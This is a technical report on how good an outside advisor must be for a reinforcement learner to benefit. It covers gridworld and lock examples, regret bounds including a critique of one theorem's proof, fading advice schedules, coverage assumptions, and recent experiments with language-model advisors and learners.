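# What an Advice Source Needs for Reinforcement Learning to Benefit from It

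## Advice, learners and what counts as a benefit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Trial and error is slow, and on a hard task the learner may never come across the reward. Researchers therefore often add an outside advisor, such as a person, another program or a language model, that suggests actions or demonstrates behaviour. An imperfect advisor can still be worth having, but how imperfect it can be depends on what the learner does with the advice and on what counts as a benefit.

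### A small gridworld

As an example, suppose a learner moves around a grid four squares wide and three high. It starts in the bottom left corner, the exit is in the bottom right corner, and the two squares between them are pits. On each turn the learner moves up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. Reaching the exit earns a reward of 10, falling into a pit earns −10, and every other move earns 0. Reaching the exit or a pit ends the attempt, or episode, and the learner then starts again.

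The squares are the states of this problem and the moves are its actions. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Two policies matter here. One takes the short route of five moves (up, right three times, down), two of which end directly above a pit. The other takes the long route of seven moves, up to the top row, across, and down, and is never next to a pit after the first move.

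One compares the two by their return, which is the total reward of an episode or, more often, a discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. Here r₁ is the reward for the first move, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the short route has a return of 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56 and the long route has a return of 0.9⁶ × 10 = 5.31.

V(s) is the expected return from following a given policy from state s onward, so V at the start is 6.56 under the short-route policy and 5.31 under the long-route one. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In the square above the start, moving right is worth 7.29 and moving up is worth 5.90, assuming optimal play afterwards. A learner that knew these optimal Q values could simply pick the action with the largest value in each state.

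It doesn't know them, so it has to estimate them. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, keeps a table of estimates and after every move applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate. In words, the old estimate moves part of the way towards the reward that just arrived plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action. For the estimates to become right everywhere, the learner must keep trying actions that do not currently look best. This is exploration, and it can be expensive. A learner that moves purely at random in this grid reaches the exit in about 6% of episodes and ends in a pit in all the others.

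Regret measures such losses. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* defines it as the expected reward lost by running the learning algorithm instead of behaving optimally from the beginning. Each trip by the long route adds 1.25 to regret, and a fall on the first move adds 16.56, about as much as thirteen long trips.

### What advisors provide

The idea of instructing such a program is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In 1959, John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a system that would learn by being told. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, classify later forms of advice by how the advisor delivers them. General rules, such as "never step into a pit", are given before training and apply throughout. Other advice applies to a particular moment. A suggestion recommends an action in the current state, while approval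 or criticism judges an action the learner has already taken. A correction criticises an action and also names the right one. In a demonstration, the advisor performs the task, so Najar and Chetouani treat demonstrations as separate from advice. This report uses "advice" to cover both.

These forms of advice require different knowledge. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that a critic needs only to recognise a bad result. Someone who suggests actions usually has to know the right one beforehand, but a suggestion carries more information. Choosing one move out of four gives the learner two bits, compared with one bit for "right" or "wrong". The same researchers had ten people criticise a learner and ten others suggest actions to it, none of them with a background in machine learning.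 Those who suggested actions were more accurate, gave more advice per episode and kept at it for longer. The study was small, but it is evidence against the assumption that criticism is easier for people.

The advisor need not be a person. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, also list other trained agents, stores of past examples, and extra reward functions that encode some of a designer's knowledge of the task. Language models have since become advisors too, and *MIRA* (2026) describes several roles for them, including scoring the learner's behaviour, writing reward code and proposing candidate actions. Each answer from a language model takes time, money and energy, a problem that *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (2026) addresses. Another approach is to consult the model only at the start. Kadkol and Wong (2026),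 in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, had the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 write a short program of if-then rules for each task, and that program then advised the learner. The rules needed no corrections for the simplest task and about six rounds of corrections for the longest.

Action advising, which Torrey and Taylor (2013) set out in *Teaching on a Budget*, requires the least of the two parties. A trained agent watches the learner and may suggest an action a limited number of times. It cannot inspect or change anything inside the learner, and the learner sees the suggestions but not the values behind them. The two agents may use different learning algorithms and describe the state in different terms, since they need to share only a set of actions and a way to communicate.

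### Four benefits

"The advice helped" can mean at least four things: the learner reached a given standard in fewer episodes, collected more reward while training, ended up with a better policy, or made fewer dangerous mistakes along the way. Papers often treat one of these as if it implied the rest, although Taylor and Stone (2009) warned in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* that a method can do better on one measure and worse on another.

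Suppose a single advisor in the gridworld knows only the long route, and the learner follows its suggestions for seven episodes. All the learner's estimates start at zero and its learning rate is 1. Each episode then carries the value of the exit back by one move, so after the seventh the learner's table holds the long route's exact return, 5.31, at the start square. The learner has reached the exit seven times and never fallen, whereas a learner moving at random would probably not have reached the exit once. The advisor has done very well on speed, reward so far and safety.

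The advice now stops, and the final policy depends on exploration. If the learner always takes the action with the highest estimate, it stays on the long route, because every action off that route still has its initial estimate of zero. It ends with 5.31, whereas an unaided learner that kept exploring would eventually have reached 6.56. On this one measure, the advice has caused what Taylor and Stone call negative transfer, in which help leaves the learner worse off. If the learner instead keeps trying other moves occasionally, it will eventually discover the middle row and settle on the short route, as it would have without the advisor. In both cases the advisor speeds up learning but does not improve the final policy.

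The starting estimates also matter. If they had been high instead of zero, the learner would have left the advised route at once to try everything else. Torrey and Taylor chose low starting estimates in their experiments because learners with high estimates delay repeating the advised actions and so benefit less.

Torrey and Taylor expected advice to speed up learning, not to raise final performance, and they compared learners by the area under the learning curve. Their most telling case comes from Pac-Man, where a random player averages 250 points. An agent with a crude description of the game can learn to score about 2,600, and one with a better description about 3,800. Torrey and Taylor let the weaker kind advise the stronger kind, with a budget of 1,000 suggestions, roughly half the moves in one well-played game. Learning sped up under the two rules that saved suggestions for the learner's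 likely mistakes, and the learners went on to outscore their advisors. Advice made no significant difference under the two simpler rules, and it never did harm.

Those scores come from separate test episodes in which the advisor gave no advice. This precaution matters because, while an advisor is choosing some of the moves, a high score may reflect the advisor's skill more than what the learner has learned. In an experiment in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026), a network that saw only part of a simulated four-legged robot's state learned to control the robot with guidance from a second network. It collected a reward of about 2,500 per episode with the guidance, but only about 1,400 without it after training. The first figure is relevant to someone who wants reward during training, but only the second measures the policy the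 network learned.

Learning speed and final quality are harder to tell apart in practice than in the gridworld, because every experiment stops at some point. Kadkol and Wong wrote three sets of advice rules by hand (bad, good and best) for tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of gridworlds with keys, doors and boxes. On the two easier tasks, walking to a goal and unlocking a door, learners with all three kinds of advice reached a similar return within a million steps, so the quality of the advice mainly affected early learning. On the harder task, which was to unlock a door, put down the key and fetch a box from the next room, learners with bad advice stayed at a return of about 0.1, while learners with the other two kinds started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving. Better advice may have produced a better final policy on this task, but the results can't confirm it, because the learners with bad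 advice may only have been slow, and the others had not levelled off when training ended.

In a further experiment on that task, Kadkol and Wong replaced one skill of an otherwise perfect advisor with random moves. The advisor scored about 0.56 by itself when it moved at random instead of heading for the door, and about 0.2 when it moved at random instead of heading for the box. Learners ended above their advisor in both cases, although in the second they did so only near the end of training. An unaided learner stayed near zero throughout. Both advisors were mediocre in absolute terms but far better than the unaided learner, so this is a weaker test of advice than beating a learner that can already make progress alone.

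Safety is the benefit most clearly separate from the others. Turchetta (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, describes an automatic instructor that steps in when a learner is about to violate a safety constraint. The instructor doesn't need to know how to do the task well or how the environment works. In the gridworld, an advisor that could only recognise the edge of a pit would prevent every fall, even without knowing where the exit is.

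### The uses of advice

A learner, or its designer, can do several things with the same suggestion:

- It can obey every suggestion, which turns it into a "deterministic actuator for the teacher", in the phrase of *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017).
- It can explore with the advice, trying the suggested actions to see where they lead and judging them by its own estimates afterwards.
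- It can compare the suggestion with the action it would have taken itself, and take whichever promises the higher return.
- It can treat the suggestion as evidence about which action is best, and weigh it against its own experience.
- Its designer can build the advice into the reward or the policy, so that the recommended behaviour earns something extra or is more likely from the outset.
- It can delegate, handing over control in states where its own mistakes would be too costly.

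Earlier work with a single advisor assumed that the advisor was optimal and that the learner always followed its advice, according to *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings* (2016). Dropping those assumptions raises the question of how good an advisor must be, which requires a standard of comparison. The natural standard is the baseline, meaning what the learner would do or achieve without an advisor. Does each of these uses require an advisor that outperforms the baseline?

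Whether an advised learner outperforms an unaided one can depend on how many episodes are counted. Suppose the unaided learner accumulates 100 in regret before it settles on the short route, and none after that, while a learner that always follows the long-route advisor accumulates 1.25 in every episode. The regret ratio ρ, the advisor's regret divided by the baseline's, is then just below 1 for a run of 79 episodes and just above 1 for a run of 81.

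## When the learner simply follows the advice

The simplest way for a learner to use advice is to follow it, either always or some of the time. This use should be the most likely to require an advisor that outperforms the baseline, because the learner repeats the advisor's mistakes. *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings*, by Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor, formalizes this intuition as a theorem.

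### The regret factor

In their setup, the learner works in rounds. During round i, it follows the advisor with weight βᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, and its own current policy with weight 1 − βᵢ. If there are several advisors, a majority vote merges them into one. After each round, an existing algorithm, REGAL.C, computes a new policy from the data. It counts where each action has led, considers every model of the environment compatible with those counts, and picks the best policy for the most favourable model. The baseline is REGAL.C without an advisor.

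Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor measure regret over T steps against the highest average reward per step that any policy can earn. An optimal advisor therefore has a regret ratio ρ of 0, and an advisor whose regret is twice the baseline's has ρ = 2.

Suppose the weight is the same β in every round, and the baseline's regret is R. For a share β of the time the learner loses reward at the advisor's rate, and for the rest it loses reward at its own, so its regret is

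β · ρR + (1 − β) · R = (1 − β + ρβ) R.

With β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.4, the factor is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the learner loses 30% less than it would alone. With the same β and ρ = 2, the factor is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the learner loses 50% more. The factor equals 1 + β(ρ − 1), which is below 1 only if ρ is below 1. Changing β makes the gain or loss larger or smaller but can't turn one into the other, so the best β for an advisor with ρ above 1 is zero. Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor accordingly recommend that a learner ignore an advisor it knows to be poor.

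Their theorem puts this factor in front of REGAL.C's own guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the advised learner's regret is

O( (1 − β + ρβ) · H · S · √(A T log(AT/δ)) ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and H limits how much the starting state can matter in the long run. This is the strongest case for requiring an advisor to beat the baseline. It needs no details about how the advisor works or where it goes wrong, only its total regret.

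### Weak points in the theorem

The theorem gives an upper bound on regret, and a larger upper bound does not prove that bad advice hurts. A learner whose regret is guaranteed to stay below 150 may still have lower regret than one guaranteed to stay below 100. Proving harm would require a lower bound on the advised learner's regret, which the paper does not give. The O(·) notation also ignores constant factors, so for fixed β and ρ it cannot strictly distinguish 0.7 from 1.5.

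There is a more serious problem in the appendix, where the proof breaks down for exactly the advisors it is supposed to condemn. Let R be the regret that the learner's own policies would have over all the rounds, and let X be the part of R from the rounds the learner controls itself. The advised rounds cost at most ρ(R − X), so the total is at most

ρ(R − X) + X = ρR + (1 − ρ)X.

Two lemmas show that R is at most some bound B and that X is at most (1 − β)B. If ρ is below 1, both terms have positive coefficients, so replacing R and X with their upper bounds gives the stated result, (1 − β + ρβ)B. If ρ is above 1, the coefficient of X is negative. The upper bound on X then doesn't help, because X might be close to zero, leaving almost nothing to subtract. As long as X is not negative, the argument still proves that the total is at most ρB. For β = 0.5 and ρ = 2, this bound is 2B, while the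 stated formula gives 1.5B.

A smaller error in the proof affects the bound for good advisors too. A single coin toss decides who controls each round, and the learner may be unlucky. The proof should add an allowance for this bad luck to the bound, but it subtracts the allowance instead.

In the theorem, β is the smallest weight the learner uses in any round. Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor recommend weights that shrink exponentially, and their experiments used 0.5ⁱ over ten rounds, so the smallest weight is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The factor is then 0.9994 for ρ = 0.4 and 1.001 for ρ = 2, so the theorem predicts almost no difference between a good advisor and a bad one under this schedule.

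The simple averaging argument still holds if the weight is constant and the learner performs in its own rounds just as it would have without an advisor. But it assumes that the advised steps don't affect what the learner knows, so it leaves out any benefit from reaching states the learner would not have found alone.

### Why advice has to fade

Even when the arithmetic is right, whether an advisor is worth following depends on T, as it did for the long-route advisor in the gridworld. An advisor that never improves and earns 0.1 less reward per step than optimal behavior has a regret of 0.1T. Suppose the unaided learner's regret is 20√T, which grows at the same square-root rate as REGAL.C's guarantee, apart from a logarithm.

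| Steps T | Advisor's regret | Unaided learner's regret | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1 |
| 160,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 2 |

The learner overtakes the advisor at T = 40,000. An advisor that lost only 0.05 per step would stay ahead until T = 160,000. In general, an advisor that loses ε per step falls behind a learner with regret c√T after (c/ε)² steps, so every imperfect fixed advisor eventually fails the test, though this may take a very long time. A mediocre advisor is more useful in a large problem than in a small one, because c grows in proportion to the number of states in REGAL.C's guarantee. With ten times as many states, the advisor stays ahead for a hundred times as long.

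A constant weight of 0.5 on this advisor loses an average of 0.05 reward per step for as long as training continues. If the weight starts at 0.5 and halves after every 200 steps, the advisor chooses about 200 actions in total, however long training lasts. At 0.1 reward per action, the total loss is about 20, so the average loss per step shrinks as training goes on. Even a much worse advisor does limited damage on this schedule, provided its mistakes have no lasting consequences.

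The best time to stop following the advisor is well before step 40,000. A regret of 20√t grows by about 10/√t per step, so after step 10,000 an unaided learner loses less than the advisor's 0.1 per step. Suppose the learner follows the advisor until then and learns as much from the advised steps as it would have from its own. It will have lost 1,000 instead of 2,000, and it will keep that advantage. If it learned nothing from the advised steps, the advice would only have postponed its learning. It would start from scratch at step 10,000, and by step 40,000 its regret would be 1,000 + 20√30,000, or about 4,460, compared with 4,000 for a learner that never had an advisor.

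Fading also protects the final policy. Zhan and Taylor (2015) proved in *Online Transfer Learning in Reinforcement Learning Domains* that Q-learning still converges to the optimal values after any finite number of suggestions, good or bad. The standard convergence proof requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, with suitable learning rates, and a finite number of suggestions doesn't prevent this. The gridworld learner stayed on the long route because it had stopped exploring, which breaks this condition. By the same reasoning, finite advice can't improve the final performance of a learner that converges anyway, and can only change how much reward it loses while learning.

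### What bad advisors did in experiments

Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor tested their fading schedule on three tasks:

- a combination lock, which is a chain of states where only the last one pays a positive reward
- an 11-by-11 gridworld of four rooms, in which moves go astray 20% of the time
- Block Dude, a puzzle game in which the player moves two blocks to get through a maze.

Each run had ten rounds of 200 steps, and each learning curve averaged ten runs. One kind of advisor suggested optimal actions, another suggested random ones, and the third always suggested the action with the lowest Q value.

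With optimal advice, the learner performed about as well as the optimal policy. Learning without advice beat learning with random or worst-action advice, which supports the claim that bad advisors hurt. Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor also report that learners with bad advisors still learned to behave optimally, as expected, since the schedule had almost removed the advice by the last round.

These experiments used only perfect or terrible advisors, so they don't test the threshold at ρ = 1. Testing it would require advisors slightly better and slightly worse than the baseline. The experiments also set δ to 0.8, at which the theorem's guarantee holds with a probability of only 20%.

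Zhan and Taylor's earlier results are less favourable to the threshold. Their learner had to cross a chain of 50 states by moving left or right, and each step reduced its total reward by 1. Its advisor could make 1,000 suggestions. The table gives the average total reward over 300 trials.

| Advisor | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal (always right) | −29,007 |
| Random | −41,671 |
| None | −42,355 |
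| Worst (always left) | −43,965 |

Random advice was slightly better than none. The difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Yet the random advisor on its own was far worse than the baseline. Crossing such a chain by random moves takes about 2,450 steps on average, or about 735,000 over the 300 training episodes, whereas the unaided learner took about 42,000. An advisor that fails the test by a wide margin still helped here, perhaps because random moves spread the learner along the chain. The worst advisor slowed the learner, but only by about 1.6 steps per suggestion.

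In Pac-Man, total scores over training followed the expected order: about 342,000 with good advice, 318,000 with none, 313,000 with random advice and 308,000 with the worst advice. Final scores were much closer. The groups with good advice, no advice and the worst advice ended within 30 points of one another, at around 3,760, and the group with the worst advice scored highest. The group with random advice ended about 100 points lower, so in practice the effects of bad advice may take longer to wear off than these runs lasted.

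The chain result also bears on the definition of negative transfer. Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor say that negative transfer occurs when ρ is above 1, and for an advisor trained on a different task they derive a condition for it:

The learner earns more reward in the new task than the advisor does.

The advisor's reward in its old task appears on both sides and cancels, so the condition is just that the advisor earns less in the new task than the learner's own policy does. It follows, as the paper notes, that an excellent advisor can cause negative transfer if the learner is better still, and that checking the condition means running the advisor in the new task, which usually takes substantial resources. But this definition compares the advisor with the unaided learner, whereas Taylor and Stone's usage, which this report follows, compares the advised learner with the unaided one. Random advice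 on the chain counts as negative transfer under the first definition and positive transfer under the second.

### Choosing among supplied policies

A learner with several advisors could also try each of them and keep the best. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice*, Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill (2013) gave a learner a set of fixed policies and no policy of its own. The learner scores each policy optimistically, adding a margin for uncertainty to its average reward so far. It runs the policy with the highest score until that policy's total steps have doubled or its rewards fall too far below the score, in which case the learner temporarily discards it. The margins shrink as data accumulate, so the learner increasingly runs the better policies.

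This learner's regret relative to the best policy in the set grows roughly as √(mT), regardless of the number of states and actions. By contrast, the regret guarantee of UCRL2, a standard algorithm that learns from scratch, grows in proportion to the number of states. In a 64-state gridworld, the selecting learner had lower regret than UCRL2 throughout 100,000 steps.

One of the supplied policies in that experiment was optimal, so the results don't show the method's main weakness, which is that the learner can't do better than the best policy in the set. If that policy earns μ⁺ per step and the optimum is μ\*, the learner loses a further T(μ\* − μ⁺) over T steps. With a gap of 0.1, this loss is the same straight line that the unaided learner crossed at 40,000 steps. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that over a long run their learner may do worse than one without advice. They left open whether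 one algorithm could guarantee both small regret when a supplied policy is nearly optimal and eventual optimality when none is.

A partial solution is to let the learner develop its own policy and use the supplied ones less and less. *An Optimal Online Method of Selecting Source Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) does this with Q-learning. In early episodes the learner mostly tries supplied policies, favouring those that have earned the most reward, and later it mostly explores by itself. The method converges to the optimal policy. In a navigation task where none of the supplied policies led to the right room, it did almost exactly as well as plain Q-learning, so the useless policies did practically no harm. An older method without this schedule was less reliable when the goal lay on the way to another goal for which the learner had a supplied policy. In two runs out of ten, the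 learner settled on that policy instead of its own, because it was nearly right and earned enough reward to keep.

*Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to the combined guarantee. Its method alternates between several algorithms, each with a claimed limit on its regret. It keeps the regret allowed by each limit roughly equal and eliminates any algorithm that exceeds its limit. Suppose one of two algorithms is the advisor from the table, with a limit of 0.1T, and the other is the learner, with a limit of 20√T. If both limits hold, the total regret is at most about twice the smaller one. After 2,500 rounds that is 500, half of the unaided learner's 1,000. After a million rounds it is 40,000, twice the learner's 20,000 but well below the advisor's 100,000. If some limits are wrong, the total regret is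 still within a factor of the best valid limit, though the factor may be larger. The paper answers Azar and colleagues' question only in part, because most of its analysis concerns problems in which an action does not affect the next situation, and it applies the method to only one class of sequential problems.

### Fading in recent systems

Language-model agents provide the clearest recent test of whether an advisor must beat the baseline. In *Guide, Then Let Go*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained such agents on household instructions, online shopping and simulated science experiments, using small trained models as advisors for larger learners. The learner chooses its own actions but follows the advisor through its training objective, which rewards success and, at each step, pushes the learner's output probabilities towards the advisor's. Huang and colleagues weighted this push by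 1 minus the ratio of the learner's success rate to the advisor's, and permanently removed the advisor once the learner had caught up.

The table gives average success rates in per cent, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Advisor and learner | Advisor alone | Learner, reward only | Learner, constant weight | Learner, fading weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 7 | 40.9 | 53.0 | 39.1 | 64.8 |
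| 1.5 and 14 | 40.9 | 61.9 | 40.9 | 66.3 |
| 3 and 7 | 50.8 | 53.0 | 51.2 | 64.7 |

In every pairing, the advisor is worse than the policy the learner reaches on rewards alone. If the weight on the advice stays constant, the learner ends within two points of its advisor and below the unaided learner, which is consistent with the averaging argument. The same advisor raises the final result by 4 to 12 points if the weight fades instead.

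The advisor's usefulness depended on how good the learner was at the time. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues took a learner at several stages of its training and continued each for 15 updates, with and without the advisor. The advisor's contribution shrank as the learner caught up and became negative once the learner had passed it. To help, an advisor therefore has to be better than the learner currently is, but it does not have to be better than the learner could eventually become alone.

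The exact schedule for fading the weight seems less important than fading it at all. A weight that fell linearly to zero over 20 updates averaged 68.3% on three of the test sets, close to the adaptive rule's 69.7%, but fading over 40 updates gave 59.6% and over 60 gave 63.3%. These differences may be partly noise, since the repeated evaluations all used the same trained model. The gap of 13 to 26 points between fading and constant weights is much harder to attribute to noise.

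Giving advice a constant weight does less harm when the advisor remains better than the learner. In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematical problems with a much stronger advisor, which averaged 68.6 on the tests. The learner scored 43.4 with rewards alone, 44.1 with a constant weight on the advice and 45.6 with a weight that fell steadily. Reducing the weight still helped, but the constant weight did no harm because the learner never got near the advisor's level.

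A learner can keep following advice that is no longer useful, even after the advisor has stopped giving it. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, the learner stores suggestions and reuses them in similar states. When it reused them more freely, it did better early in training, but it kept applying suggestions that no longer suited it and failed to converge.

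The advisor's skill limits how good the learner can get only if the learner keeps copying it. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), the learner instead uses the direction in which training had changed the advisor. An advisor that solved 29.0% of a set of logic puzzles helped a model twice its size reach about 88%, far more than the larger model reached with rewards alone. Better-trained advisors still generally made the larger model learn faster.

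## When advice guides exploration

A learner that uses advice to explore, instead of simply following it, can drop suggestions that turn out badly, so it need not repeat the advisor's mistakes. The advice may also lead it to rewards it would almost never find by chance, even if the advisor's own return is zero.

### A ten-step lock

For example, a learner might have to make ten correct choices in a row to open a lock. Each step offers two actions, one right and one wrong. A wrong choice ends the episode with no reward, and opening the lock earns a reward of 1. A learner that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or once in 1,024 episodes on average.

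Suppose an advisor knows nine of the choices but always gets the fifth one wrong. By itself it never opens the lock, so it does even worse than random play. Now let the learner toss a coin at every step, following the advisor on heads and choosing at random on tails. At the nine steps the advisor knows, the learner is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. At the fifth step it has to ignore the advisor and also guess correctly, which has a probability of 0.25. The chance of opening the lock is

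0.75⁹ × 0.25 = 0.0188,

or about once in 53 episodes. That is 19 times as often as random play, with the help of an advisor that never succeeds.

The learner has to toss the coin at every step. If it tossed only once per episode, it would follow an advisor that always fails in half of its episodes, and would open the lock once in 2,048 episodes. Success also depends on how often the learner follows the advisor. If it does so with probability w, it succeeds with probability ((1 + w)/2)⁹ × (1 − w)/2. This is highest at w = 0.8, where the lock opens once in 26 episodes, and drops to zero at w = 1. If the advisor is wrong at m of the ten steps, the best w is 1 − m/5, so a little advice helps as long as m is below five, but too much can make the learner do worse than with no advice. With m = 4, for example, a learner that follows the advisor half the time succeeds only once in about 1,440 episodes.

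The learner also has to learn from its successes. Suppose it uses Q-learning with starting estimates of zero, a learning rate of 1 and no discounting. From its first success, it learns only the tenth choice. The next time it gets the first nine choices right, it learns the ninth, and so on back to the first. If it explores in the same way throughout and its advisor is always wrong at the fifth step, it learns all ten choices, including the fifth, in about 184 episodes on average, compared with 2,046 for random play.

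Whether advice helps therefore depends on whether the learner succeeds more often with it than without it. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a version of this for language models that practise on problems with a right answer. The model first makes several attempts without hints, each with success probability p. If they all fail, it makes some more with hints, each with success probability s. For the same total number of attempts, hints raise the chance of at least one success exactly when s is greater than p, whatever the advisor's own success rate. In the lock, p is 1/1,024 and s is 1/53.

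One success can greatly help such a model learn, because a common training method compares several attempts at the same problem, and the reward provides no learning signal if they all fail. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with language agents, advice made groups in which every attempt failed much rarer early in training.

### Coverage

The lock advisor is useful because it leads the learner through most of the states on the way to the reward. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this property, called coverage. In its method, the advisor plays the first h steps of each episode and the learner plays the rest. At first h is large, so the learner usually starts close to the goal and has little left to learn. As the learner's results improve, h shrinks until the learner plays the whole episode.

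Let d(s, h) be the probability that an optimal policy is in state s at step h, and g(s, h) the same probability for the advisor. Uchendu and colleagues assume that there is a number C such that

d(s, h) / g(s, h) ≤ C for every state s and every step h.

If C is 20 and the optimal policy always visits a particular state at a given step, the advisor reaches that state at the same step in at least 5% of episodes. The ratio applies to whatever features of the state determine the right action, so the advisor may reach an equivalent state instead. The advisor can be "arbitrarily bad in terms of choosing actions" in these states, provided that it still reaches the later ones often enough. In research on learning from recorded data, the data must usually contain the right actions as well as the right states.

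A good return doesn't guarantee good coverage. In the gridworld, the long-route advisor earns most of the possible return, but no finite C works for it because it never enters the squares directly above the pits, which the short route passes through.

The proof of the method's guarantee works backwards from the end of the episode. The advisor plays up to the last step, and the learner tries out actions there until it has a good rule. Then the advisor stops one step earlier, the learner works out that step, and the rule it already has finishes the episode. Each stage is a single decision, which simple trial and error can handle. But the learner becomes accurate only on average over the states the advisor reaches. If the advisor reaches a state 1/C times as often as the optimal policy does, errors there can count C times as much in the end. With a suitable rule for trying out actions, the learner's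 return after T episodes falls short of the optimum by at most an amount of order

C · H^(5/2) · A · √(S/T),

where H is the length of an episode and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. To keep this limit the same, T has to grow with C². An advisor that reaches the necessary states half as often therefore requires four times as many episodes.

By contrast, a learner that acts at random until it finds a reward needs about 2^H episodes to open a lock with H steps even once. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of advice, because methods such as UCRL2, which deliberately try actions whose outcomes are uncertain, avoid needing exponentially many episodes without any advice. However, these methods require uncertainty estimates, which are hard to obtain with neural networks.

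The lock advisor fails the coverage assumption because it never gets past the fifth step. But the coin-tossing mixture is also a policy, and it reaches the tenth step about once in 40 episodes. If the mixture serves as the guide, C is 40 and the guarantee applies. So the advisor and the learner's random moves only need to cover the important states together. Tan and Xu (2024) argue similarly that recorded data need not include everything an optimal policy does if the learner can "fill in the gaps" by exploring.

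Uchendu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot arm with two tasks, lifting any object and lifting one particular object. The advisor was a network that imitated a small set of successful demonstrations. The learner without an advisor also had some help, because it had the same demonstrations in its memory. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Task and number of demonstrations | Advisor alone | Learner without advisor | Learner with advisor |
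|---|---|---|---|
| Any object, 20 | 19 | 0 | 91 |
| Any object, 200 | 23 | 92 | 92 |
| Particular object, 20 | 5 | 29 | 54 |
| Particular object, 200 | 16 | 44 | 52 |

In the last three rows, the advisor is much worse than the learner becomes without it, yet the advice either helps or makes no difference. The 29% is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 20 points between runs. In another test, the advisor was a policy that could lift objects in general but picked up the right one only 5% of the time, by luck. Its advice still helped, presumably because reaching for any object brings the arm to useful positions.

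Choosing h at random in every episode led to about the same final results as shrinking it gradually. This suggests that visiting the right states matters more than the order in which the learner practises them. An advisor that keeps the learner away from those states can do harm. In an example from Uchendu and colleagues, an advisor that stands still in a maze could make learning slower than random exploration until the advisor's part of the episode shrinks to nothing.

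### Advisors with missing skills

Kadkol and Wong studied in more detail what happens when an advisor lacks some of the knowledge it needs. They used the key, door and box task described earlier, in which the only reward comes at the end. The eight skills in the language model's program were finding the key, picking it up, going to the door, opening it, carrying the key to a free spot, dropping it, finding the box and picking it up. Kadkol and Wong took the first four skills and finding the box, and replaced them with random moves, first one at a time and then in all ten pairs. This gave 15 advisors, and they trained five learners with each.

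The learners were deep Q-networks, which do Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. They explored much as in the lock example. At the start of training, a quarter of their moves were random, a quarter came from the advisor and half followed their own estimates. The random and advised shares then fell to 2.5% each over the first fifth of training.

Kadkol and Wong compared two ways of preparing the network before this training began. In one, they ran the advisor, kept only the successful episodes and trained the network on them. This gave the network values for the actions the advisor had taken, but no direct information about the alternatives. The network tended to prefer whatever the advisor had done, including mistakes.

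The other method used only the values of the states the advisor reached:

1. Record 200 episodes of the advisor, including failures, and train a network to imitate it. The advisor could see the whole grid, while the imitator saw only what the learner would see.
2. Run the imitator for another 200 episodes and calculate, for every moment, the discounted reward that followed.
3. Train a network to predict this reward from the current observation o. The prediction is V(o).
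4. Start the learner with Q(o, a) = V(o) for every action a.

This learner has no preference between actions at first, but it gets useful feedback from single moves long before it reaches the box. Suppose V is 0.5 where the learner stands and 0.6 one square closer to the key. With γ = 0.99, the Q-learning target for moving closer is 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594, so the estimate for that action goes up. The target for an action that changes nothing is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, so that estimate goes down slightly.

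Learners prepared with the advisor's actions began with fairly high returns in most cases, fell to nearly zero between 500,000 and a million steps, and then slowly recovered. With one skill missing, they had reached only about 0.4 to 0.7 by two million steps. The weakest case, the pair of picking up the key and finding the box, ended at about 0.2.

Kadkol and Wong think the collapse happened because new experience overwrote the imitated behaviour before the learner had learned the missing skill. Only the last move of a successful episode earns a reward, and each update carries its value back just a few steps. Bad advice makes successful episodes longer, so that value takes even more updates to reach the early moves. A smaller drop occurred even with unaltered advice on the simplest task, walking to a goal, although the learner still finished ahead of an unaided one in speed.

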